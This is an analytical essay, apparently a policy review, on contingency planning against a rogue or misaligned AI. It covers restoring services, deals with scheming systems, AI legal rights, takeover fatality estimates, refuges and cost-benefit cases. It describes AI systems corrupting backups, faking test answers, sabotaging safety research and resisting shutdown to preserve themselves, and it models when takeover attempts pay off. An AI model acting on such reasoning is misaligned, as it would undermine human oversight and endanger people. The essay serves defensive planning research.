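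Jackson recommends limits on how fast AI agents can act, so that a faulty agent cannot place thousands of orders before anyone notices. He also wants infrastructure operators to remain able to operate without AI, and data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without cutting off everyone else. The last measure would make a shutdown less harmful, and many businesses would want it anyway.

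But firms will not fund every precaution out of commercial interest. Jackson concedes that non-AI fallbacks cost money to maintain, and that a firm may not bother to protect itself if a careless neighbour can still bring it down. Preparations for ordinary accidents also tend to fall well short of what a national blackout would require. For example, a company may sensibly keep only enough fuel for the longest power cut it has ever had.

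Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose making the systems that support AI more resilient to deter conflict between states on the way to AI that matches human abilities. Their proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, is based on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that the opposite approach, threatening to destroy a rival's AI projects, is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This supports resilience against an enemy state, which can usually be deterred, but deterrence may not work on a rogue AI.

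A capable adversary is also the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Unlike a storm, a rogue AI might deliberately disable the backups before it attacked, or corrupt them slowly and wait until people relied on them. If people permanently lost control of the economy and the armed forces, no backup would restore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such an AI is unlikely to gain that much power, so the dispute is partly about that likelihood rather than about policy. Resilience probably deserves the priority they give it against accidents and mediocre agents. Against a capable system, it mainly gives people time, which is useful only if somebody can contain and remove the system. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats resilience as one of seven areas, alongside measures such as transparency and the verification of agreements between states. This broader approach seems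 wiser than making resilience the main policy, since all its measures are meant to be cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own development.

### Bringing services back

*Modeling social resilience* points out that infrastructure does not recover by itself. People have to repair it in an order that works. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators begin with the few that can start alone and use these to start others. Operators need communications to coordinate this, and the communications need power. Batteries and radios kept for the purpose can let them communicate before the grid is restored.

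Electricity would presumably go next to water systems and hospitals. If preparation has kept such basic services running, Gruetzemacher expects recovery to focus on government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains.

A rogue AI complicates the order in which services are restored because it may use the same services as everyone else. Responders should remove the AI before they restore the services it needs, but people cannot go without water until the last copy is found. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders might restore power while keeping networks disconnected. Hospitals and pumping stations could then work, but the AI would also have electricity again, and any copies in the same building might still communicate with each other. Grid operators would need their own control links that the AI could not reach.

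Restored systems also have to be trustworthy. Suppose a rogue AI spent 30 days altering a bank's records before anyone noticed. Yesterday's backup would contain the alterations, while a backup from five weeks ago would be clean but lack every payment since. The bank could restore the older backup and rebuild the missing weeks from other banks' records and customers' receipts. This would be slow and would work only if the AI had not altered those records too.

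Customers have to believe the result as well, or they may withdraw their money as soon as the bank reopens. Jackson therefore recommends being able to find out quickly what went wrong, both to fix it and to restore public confidence. Operators who no longer trust the AI in a system can run the system without it if they have kept the means and the people to do so.

Plans for continuity of government settle who takes over if leaders die or cannot be reached, where they will work and how they will communicate. Gruetzemacher is sceptical that such plans would work, citing Garrett Graff's history of the US government's preparations to survive a nuclear war. A rogue AI could also imitate a president's voice and issue false orders, a problem those planners did not face. Leaders and officials would need a way to confirm one another's identity without the network, such as meeting in person or using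 codes printed on paper beforehand.

Gruetzemacher adds that restoring infrastructure would be inadequate if the recovery concentrated power or closed off future choices. For example, an emergency government that controls the only working network could decide which newspapers and opposition parties get back online. Restoring independent courts and several communications companies early would make that harder, though rebuilding one central network might be quicker.

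## Reducing the harm if control cannot be regained

People can restore courts and communications only if they regain control. There is a small body of work on what could make the outcome less bad if they never do. Most of it concerns choices that developers would have to make years earlier, while they were still training the system or could still offer it something that served its goals.

### Dispositions to prefer in a misaligned system

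Lukas Finnveden discusses "backup plans for misaligned AI" in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), asking which traits people would want in a system that took power anyway. One is a lack of spite, where spite means wanting to frustrate others' wishes for its own sake. Human sadism shows that such a desire can arise naturally. Another is diminishing returns to resources, because a system that gains much less from its second galaxy than from its first has less reason to gamble for everything. A third is some concern for people getting what they themselves want.

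A developer might be able to instil these traits but still fail at alignment. Finnveden suggests that *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, may be an unnatural property that is hard to produce, while spite may be fairly easy to influence. For example, training a system only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, might make it spiteful. Researchers could compare such systems with others also trained on cooperative games.

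The obvious method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of the desired behaviour. But the behaviour would have to persist after humans had lost control, and developers cannot easily show a model that situation. Finnveden thinks fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that works only in cases people can test, and that changing a model's architecture or original training data might affect its behaviour more deeply. As a last resort, a company could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best traits. He expects this would probably fail, partly because the models might recognise the test and fake their answers.

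### Fail-safe measures and near misses

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) focuses less on human survival than on how much suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause. It uses "fail-safe" for measures that reduce this suffering if control fails. A system spreading through space might run enormous numbers of worker programs and simulations, some of which might be able to suffer. The system would not have to be cruel to run them, since even a slight benefit to its goals would be reason enough. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes with severe suffering on this scale. Much of the argument depends on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows.

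Gloor's proposals include a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. They also include a dummy goal for early experiments, which would be interesting enough to measure progress with but would lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Both proposals are easiest to imagine for a system whose goal someone has written down. Today's models have no written goal, so there is no obvious place to install a backup.

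Gloor also warns that getting alignment nearly right could be worse than getting it completely wrong. Suppose developers want a system to fill the universe with happy people, but a mistake in their description of happiness makes those people miserable. A system that cared only about making paperclips would have no reason to create those people. Finnveden hopes that a misaligned system might care slightly about humans, but a slightly wrong version of that concern could lead to a similar outcome. Concern for what people want is probably safer than a fixed idea of what is good for them, though a powerful system might satisfy it by changing what they want.

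*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a follow-up to Gloor's paper, describes this approach as so far mostly theoretical.

### When an offer beats an attempt at power

A misaligned system might accept less than total control if the alternative were a risky fight. Suppose it values full control at 100 and being switched off at 0, and thinks an attempt to take control has a 20% chance of success. If failure means being switched off, the attempt is worth 20 to it. Now suppose humans offer it a data centre of its own and promise to leave it alone, but would switch it off if they broke that promise. A system with modest aims might value the data centre at 60, so it would do better to accept if it thought the chance of humans keeping their promise was more than one in three. A system that wants as many resources as possible might value the data centre at only 1, so it would do better to fight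 even if it fully trusted the promise.

| System | Attempt at power | Offer, if it fully trusts humans | Offer, at 50% trust | Offer, at 25% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest aims | 20 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Unlimited aims | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The modest system prefers the offer if it thinks the chance that humans will keep their word is more than one in three. If it puts that chance at 25%, it makes the attempt, even though it would do much better under a deal that both sides kept. Humans could raise the offer, but it would then have to be worth more than 80. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that doubt can raise the offer needed until no deal is worth making.

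If the system valued winning at 100 and had a 70% chance of it, it would refuse an offer worth 60 even from people it trusted completely. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore concentrates on systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. For such a system, an attempt is worth about 1, while the same offer is worth 3 even if the system sees only a 5% chance that the developers will honor it. The system would also expect to be replaced by a more capable successor, which might not share its goals.

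In return for payment, the system might demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security holes it had found. This would help people avoid a takeover by a later system. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, because an AI cannot enforce a contract in court. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept the agreement.

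The system would have good reasons to distrust an offer. Developers can plant false beliefs in a model, so it may doubt that the offer is real. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that someone could later seize the AI's money, and that a company has no authority to promise it a share of humanity's future. If AI improved very quickly, there might also be little time in which a deal was both necessary and affordable.

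The post's remedy is to favour deals that both sides can complete at once, such as an irreversible payment for evidence that developers can check immediately. These are probably the most practical bargains, but they work much less well for buying a promise never to seek power, which people could verify only later, if at all. Some payments would also be dangerous, since a system could use computing power it had earned to prepare a takeover.

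### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to make cooperation more credible. They argue that under present law, humans and human-level AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has a strong reason to switch it off. The system can predict this, which gives it a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would add little, because it already expects to be switched off.

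Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as corporations can. Humans might, for instance, give a system computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and either side would lose all future trade by attacking the other. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not prevent conflict, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. A peace treaty would have a similar weakness, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

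Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year to the AI, and an attack would bring a one-time gain of 60, allowing for the risk of defeat. Peace is better for the AI if it expects more than six years of trade. If it expects people to have nothing useful to sell after four years, it does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could last longer than many people expect. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do some tasks so it could spend its own time on more valuable ones.

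That seems right about whether trade is possible, but it does not guarantee that people could live on what they earned. An attack would also become more attractive as the AI grew stronger. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. In the paper's simple economic model, under fairly weak conditions, a superintelligence that wants wealth stops short of taking everything. One idea behind the model is that a ruler who benefits from everything a population produces has a reason to keep it productive. This protects people only while they produce something the ruler wants.

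Property rights could also help an AI system entrench itself legally. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, a table of possible defences on a personal website, includes the opposite policy, barring AI systems from owning assets or signing contracts without human authorisation. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would leave many routes to catastrophic conflict open. The proposal looks most useful while neither side could easily defeat the other, and a government that adopted it would need a way to maintain that balance.

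### Whether a victorious AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that everyone would die, on the premise that a superhuman AI's final goals would give it no reason to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that an AI with nearly all the power and no such reason would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. It might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials.

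Greenblatt argues that the AI might have a reason to spare people. Keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for them might be enough. Such concern could be left over from training, or the AI might expect other civilisations that cared about humans to reward it for sparing them.

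He puts the chance of at least slight motivation at about 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if, for example, the AI were extremely impatient, or if several AI systems were locked in an industrial race where any that slowed down would fall behind. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of about 70% that slight concern would exist and would save most people from the expansion.

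Slight concern for people would not stop an AI from killing them to win or keep power, and Greenblatt also allows a small chance that it would want them dead. He guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

A reader commenting on the post puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10–15% at most. The reader argues that alignment work would have to go very well to give an AI genuine concern for humans, and in that case there would probably be no takeover. If some distorted concern did survive, the AI might satisfy it with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% would cut the 70% to about 10%, so most of the disagreement comes from this number.

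There is little evidence to settle this disagreement. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes current AI systems as somewhat human-like and broadly decent, which slightly favours Greenblatt's view. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a system that can rewrite itself, which might not keep those traits.

Even if people survived, an AI might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, and they would have lost control of their future in any case. Greenblatt therefore thinks the dispute should not greatly change what people do now. That is reasonable for prevention, which is worthwhile on either view. The dispute matters more for backup plans, because giving an AI slight concern for people would be worth much more if that were enough for it to keep them alive.

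### Refuges

Another way to save some people would be to hide them. *AI Takeover Failsafes* suggests remote communities with seed banks, hand tools and no electronics, which could survive the collapse of modern civilisation and perhaps rebuild it over centuries. It says the main counter-measure would be autonomous weapons that could find and kill remote groups, and guesses, without giving a calculation, that this ability is 15 to 30 years away.

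A refuge would be most useful in a disaster that did not involve a search for survivors. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for example through a pandemic. An isolated community might escape infection. A refuge would not help if industrial expansion made the Earth uninhabitable.

If an adversary searched for refuges, how well they were hidden would matter more than how many there were. If there were 100 and the search had a 95% chance of finding each one, at least one would almost certainly survive. If the chance were 99.9%, the search would find all of them about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the refuges are found independently, but satellites can see cultivated fields, and a single list of suppliers could reveal every site. Public fundraising for refuges would also reveal their existence to future AI systems.

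*AI Takeover Failsafes* claims that refuges would deter an AI by denying it total victory, but they could just as easily give the AI a reason to search for them. Greenblatt thinks an AI without complete dominance might kill most people because they still posed a slight threat. A community that could not fight back might therefore be safer than one that planned to retake the world, though that would depend on the AI being able to tell them apart.

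### Testing the plans without rewarding threats

Deals with AI systems are easier to study than a system's behavior after it has taken over, which nobody can safely test. Redwood Research suggests offering deals to models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities, to see whether the models accept, and adds that researchers should then keep their side of any deal. Such experiments could show which offers current models treat as credible, but they would provide much less evidence about a system powerful enough to win a conflict with humans.

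Shaping dispositions may also require many of the same skills as alignment. If researchers could confirm that a system would still lack spite after a takeover, they could probably confirm much about its other goals too. Finnveden expects research on how training shapes a model's personality to help with alignment directly, so it is a reasonable addition to alignment research, but a company that is bad at alignment should not expect to be good at this. Deals and refuges depend more on lawyers, trustees and farmers, so they compete less with alignment for researchers.

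Payments could encourage the behaviour they were meant to prevent. If a company rewarded one system for not attacking, later systems might see the news and conclude that threats were profitable. Even harmless models might claim to be misaligned so that they would be paid. Redwood Research proposes paying only systems that were actually working against their developers and could help. Paying for evidence or useful work is also safer than paying for restraint, since a system cannot earn more just by becoming more threatening.

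People might still face a threat they could not ignore. Finnveden proposes research on *surrogate goals*, which would redirect threats towards something harmless. Suppose a rogue AI threatens to destroy a city unless it receives a data centre, and another AI is negotiating on the city's behalf. If the negotiator cared as much about preserving a meaningless string of digits as about the city, the rogue AI could threaten to delete the digits instead and expect the same concession. If the talks failed, it would delete the digits and leave the city alone. The rogue AI would have to believe that the negotiator really cared about the digits. Convincing it would be especially difficult if humans made the final decision, since they presumably would not care about them.

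## Whether to prepare when failure looks unlikely

Preparing for a rogue AI costs money and attention now, and the emergency may never come. The case for preparing anyway has five premises:

1. The probability of a catastrophic failure is not negligible.
2. The loss would be very large.
3. Some plans would reduce the expected loss.
4. People have to make those plans before the crisis.
5. The plans cost less than they are worth, even after counting mistakes and misuse.

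In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security officials should be ready to adapt to AI whether or not they expect much from the technology. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends, but mostly had no plan for the hardest scenarios and had to improvise. Chorev and Predd add that some measures that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight.

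This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but all three examples are crises that did happen. A fair test would also count the crises officials prepared for that never came. Chorev and Predd also write about geopolitical upheaval in general, so their examples are poor evidence of whether a plan against a rogue AI would work or what it would cost.

### The evidence for the premises

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure run from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and dismissing that whole range as negligible would take unusual confidence. Few people doubt that the loss would be very large. There is much less evidence for the premises about plans.

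Nobody knows how well a plan would work against a dangerous rogue AI, because nobody has had to use such a plan. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that simple preparations, such as a rule for when to pause a test, could shorten a small incident, but a large one would demand much more. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ran a pilot study of the abilities governments would need in many AI crises. They have rated 13 so far, and in some loss-of-control scenarios they judged 12 of them indispensable, meaning that the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing.

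If that is right, a plan that looks nearly finished may achieve very little. Suppose a response needs 12 things to work, and they fail independently. If each has a 95% chance of working, the whole response works about 54% of the time, but that falls to about 7% if each has an 80% chance.

The pilot also supports the claim that planning has to come before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 abilities in advance, because they could not improvise them quickly enough. Existing institutions seemed better able to cope with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats than with a loss of control. These are the team's own judgements, with at most two ratings for each ability, so they are only rough evidence.

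Some questions are clearly better settled before an emergency. *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance* gives two examples: who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages are flooding their feeds. Other parts of a response can be improvised during the emergency. Hugging Face had not planned to use a Chinese model to analyse the July attack, but doing so worked well. Planning ahead matters most for legal powers, physical equipment and agreements between organisations, which all take months or years to arrange.

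### An illustrative calculation

Nobody knows the numbers that the cost premise depends on, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a catastrophic failure in the next decade would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. If the chance of failure is 1% and a plan would avert it in 5% of cases, the plan's expected benefit is 1% × 5% × $100 trillion, or $50 billion. If the chance is 0.1% and the plan would work in 1% of cases, the benefit is only $1 billion.

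The plan could also do harm. If there were a 2% chance that it led to a mistaken shutdown costing $200 billion, the expected cost would be $4 billion.

| Chance of failure in the decade | Share of failures the plan averts | Expected benefit | Benefit minus expected cost of a mistaken shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $50 billion | $46 billion |
| 1% | 1% | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| 0.1% | 5% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
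| 0.1% | 1% | $1 billion | −$3 billion |

With a 1% chance of failure and a plan that averts 5% of failures, preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a mistaken shutdown is below 25%. With the lowest figures, that chance must be below 0.5%. If the plan also cost $1 billion a year to maintain ($10 billion over the decade), preparing would be worthwhile only with the figures in the top row.

The expected benefit of an emergency plan depends as much on the plan's effectiveness as on the probability of failure, since dividing either by ten divides the benefit by ten. People argue far more about the probability, which may stay uncertain until it is too late to prepare. They could learn something about effectiveness fairly soon through rehearsals and tests.

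The size of the loss matters just as much. A figure of $100 trillion suits a terrible but recoverable disaster. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths of all of the roughly 330 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,300 trillion. At that value, even the plan in the bottom row has an expected benefit of $33 billion. Someone who values lives this way should also count any deaths that a mistaken shutdown would cause.

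### Two estimates of justified spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with that from Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

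In Jones's model, a society chooses how much consumption to give up to reduce a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a decade. His main case assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation leaves out the value of future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

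The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. By Jones's rough approximation, the first dollar of spending in his main case buys about $3 of benefit. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 30 cents, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing would also be best if spending were five times less effective than he assumes.

Jones therefore ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP a year. In about 65% of runs it was at least 1%, and in 33% it was zero. This spread is more informative than any single figure, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes.

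In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade.

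They then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They believe it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year, in case the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

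Shulman and Thornley make cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, but their estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would fail their cost-benefit test if it prevented a catastrophe in fewer than about one in 1,600. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

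Neither estimate is specific to contingency plans. Jones considers mitigation of every kind, and Shulman and Thornley would spend most of their money on biological threats and at most $10 billion on research into AI safety and governance. But the values that both estimates put on reducing risk can be used to judge a contingency plan. If cutting the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion plan would need about one chance in 65,000 of preventing such a catastrophe to pay for itself. The plan in the top row of the table has one chance in 2,000 of averting a failure, and the plan in the bottom row has one in 100,000.

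### Whether tiny probabilities should govern policy

One objection to such sums is that a large enough loss, however improbable, can justify almost anything. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the value of all future generations would demand extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They therefore count only ordinary benefits, mostly to people alive today.

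Governments already take account of risks much smaller than a 1% chance in a decade. The studies behind the official value of a life often ask what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying by one in 10,000. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's confidential risk assessment leaves out risks with less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Even a 0.1% chance over a decade is about one in 10,000 a year, ten times that threshold. A risk of that size might still be left out, because the assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

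The objection is stronger against a plan that is unlikely to work. With the lowest figures in the table, the plan averts a failure in one decade out of 100,000. An equal chance that the plan itself caused a $100 trillion disaster, perhaps through misuse of its emergency powers, would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to say which is larger. For a plan that averts a failure in one decade out of 2,000, the same chance of disaster would remove only $1 billion of the $50 billion benefit.

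Some critics think that no numerical probability is justified. Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to plan without one. A government can list very different crises and look for abilities that would help in many of them, rather than asking which crisis is most likely. This still requires judgement, since whoever chooses the scenarios is in effect deciding which ones matter.

### Whether any plan could work against a superintelligence

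Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, so in their view a response plan comes too late. Other researchers partly agree. Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for irreversible losses of control, and Vermeer doubts that existing tools would reliably stop even a system that had merely spread around the world.

A plan can be worth having even if it fails in most cases. Suppose that in 80% of catastrophic failures no plan could stop the system, and that a plan would stop it in a quarter of the rest. The plan would then avert 5% of all failures, the higher figure in the table. If 99% of cases were hopeless, the same plan would avert only 0.25%. With a 1% chance of failure, its expected benefit would then be $2.5 billion, less than the $4 billion expected cost of a mistaken shutdown.

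So the futility claim is a good reason not to plan only if nearly every failure would involve an unbeatable system. That could be true if AI went from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight. It seems less likely if weaker systems escape first, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because people can use a plan against weaker systems and learn from the attempt.

People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view also have a reason to want some of the same preparations. For example, Barnett and colleagues propose chip registers and inspections mainly to halt dangerous development before a superintelligence exists. A government that can find and switch off a data centre can do so before or after that point.

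### Whether planning weakens prevention

Economists call it *moral hazard* when people take less care because something protects them from the consequences. A company with an impressive response plan might release a riskier model, and a government might allow the release.

A little carelessness would be enough to cancel the benefit of a weak plan. If a plan averts 5% of failures, but confidence in it raises the chance of failure from 1% to 1.06%, catastrophe becomes slightly more likely than without the plan. A plan that averted half of all failures would still reduce the risk of catastrophe even if confidence in it almost doubled the chance of failure. The objection is therefore most serious when officials oversell a plan that would seldom work.

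There is no good evidence on how large this effect would be for AI. Planning could also have the opposite effect, because officials who have rehearsed a shutdown and found that they do not know whom to call may become keener on prevention. Commercial rivalry looks like a bigger threat to caution. Mengesha and colleagues note that the version of Anthropic's safety policy published in February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures.

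Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss and by charging less for buildings with sprinklers. Governments could similarly make developers pay part of the cost of responding to their own systems, and refuse to accept a response plan as a substitute for safety tests.

A related objection is that the money would do more good in prevention. That may well be true of the first dollar spent. In the example with a 1% chance of failure, a programme that cut the chance to 0.8% would be worth $200 billion, four times as much as the plan. But the plan would still be worth $40 billion afterwards. Its benefit would stay above the $4 billion expected cost of a mistaken shutdown unless prevention cut the chance of failure below 0.08%.

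Shulman and Thornley use a similar calculation to show why spending more on the same danger brings diminishing returns. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape remove 0.5 percentage points, and so does a detection system that halves the chance of catastrophe after an escape. Whichever is added second removes only 0.25 points. Each measure therefore reduces the value of the other, but the second is still worth funding if it is cheap enough.

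More prevention may not work either. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, say it remains uncertain how effective legal and policy measures are, which is a reason not to rely on one kind alone. Choosing between prevention and preparation is harder when both need the same scarce people. A security engineer who spends a year designing shutdown equipment can't spend that year protecting model weights. There is less conflict when the work falls to hospital planners and grid operators, who could hardly switch to alignment research.

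### Plans that an adversary can read

A rogue AI, or a hostile state, could study a published plan and prepare for it. Mengesha and colleagues reply that their scenarios all come from published sources and that they list what governments must do rather than how to attack them. They add that an adversary could work out the gaps anyway.

That is reasonable for a list of government functions, but less convincing for details such as which data centre has a faulty switch. Even if an adversary could discover the fault itself, reading about it would save time. A government could publish who decides, what powers they have and how courts will review them, while keeping alarm thresholds, contact codes and technical weaknesses secret. Too much secrecy, however, could leave responders as poorly informed about the plan as OpenAI's responders were about the agents' message board in July.

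### Insurance, pandemics and nuclear accidents

People often defend preparation by comparing it to insurance. A family may pay $1,200 a year to insure a $300,000 house that has a 0.3% chance of burning down. The expected loss is only $900, but losing the house would ruin them. The comparison supports spending on unlikely disasters, even somewhat more than the expected loss. But an insurer normally pays every valid claim, whereas a plan that averts 5% of failures is like a policy that pays one claim in twenty, which could be worth buying at about a twentieth of the price.

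Pandemic planning is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues say the response to Covid-19 was ineffective because the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of the disease. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. More general preparations did better. Years of research on related coronaviruses helped scientists design vaccines soon after they had the new virus's genetic sequence.

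American planners made a similar mistake after 2001. The government used 15 emergency scenarios to draw up a long list of abilities the country needed, but 12 of them involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards that threat. An AI plan written just after the Hugging Face attack could easily prepare the country for another escape from a hacking test and little else.

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident tested several preparations at once. Officials had to abandon the official emergency centre, about five kilometres from the plant, because it lost power and communications and had no filters against radioactive dust. By contrast, staff could run the response from an earthquake-resistant building that the plant's operator had opened eight months earlier. The evacuation itself was deadly for some frail people, and dozens of hospital patients died during it or soon afterwards.

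The failed emergency centre depended on services that the disaster cut off. A plan to fight a rogue AI over ordinary telephone and data networks would have the same flaw. The evacuation deaths show that responders can do serious harm even when the danger is real. None of these cases shows how events would have gone without a plan, so they are better evidence of why plans fail than of how much planning helps on average.

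Relationships between organisations seem to matter as much as written plans. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In each case, people built the networks they needed to respond only after the crisis had begun.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set the nuclear industry back by decades, and that an AI disaster could provoke a similar backlash. A well-rehearsed response might prevent that backlash, which gives people who are enthusiastic about AI and doubtful about catastrophe a reason to prepare. The argument is somewhat speculative, because the public might react to the accident itself however well officials handled it, and high construction costs also held nuclear power back.

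### What to prepare under different estimates of risk

Mengesha and colleagues try to find out which preparations make sense under very different attitudes to risk. Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber threats. They vary each scenario systematically, for example by whether anyone intends the harm and whether it is tangible. They then rate each ability by whether it would help, whether anything could replace it, and how much damage using it would do.

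Mobilising the responsible institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only abilities that would decisively change the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. Coordination helps a little in most crises, but containment more often decides the outcome.

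The researchers also looked for abilities that only the existential scenarios required and found one family, the containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. They put little weight on the exact ranking because 52 of the 65 abilities are still unrated.

The table extends this reasoning to preparations from earlier sections. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Preparation | Use if no AI ever escapes control | Main cost or danger | Estimate of risk needed to justify it |
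|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agency, contact lists and rehearsals | Any large cyberattack or software failure | Staff time | Very low |
| Separate credentials and secure logs for AI agents | Catching fraud, theft and ordinary errors | Engineering work and some inconvenience | Very low |
| Better protection of model weights | Keeping out criminals and foreign spies | Slower research | Low |
| A few days of backup for hospitals, water and payments | Storms, war and power cuts | Equipment and upkeep | Low |
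| Tested remote switches for data centres | Stopping faulty or hacked systems | Sabotage and mistaken shutdowns | Moderate |
| Standing power to shut down national networks | Perhaps a very severe cyberattack | Abuse, and great harm from an error | High |
| Tools that break into computers to hunt a rogue AI | Almost none | A second loss of control | Very high |

The preparations in the first four rows would be worth making even for someone who thinks catastrophic misalignment is nearly impossible. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting weights and designing systems to be secure from the start, which would both be sensible even if the only threat were human thieves. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two especially cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. CNAS adds regular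 exercises for both companies and officials, and a formal review after each incident. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could also introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, though this depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

The case for refuges is unusual because it depends on values as well as risk. Shulman and Thornley point out that a refuge would save only a small share of the people alive today, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it could still help humanity recover, and people may be willing to pay for that. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges without overriding anyone's preferences about the distant future.

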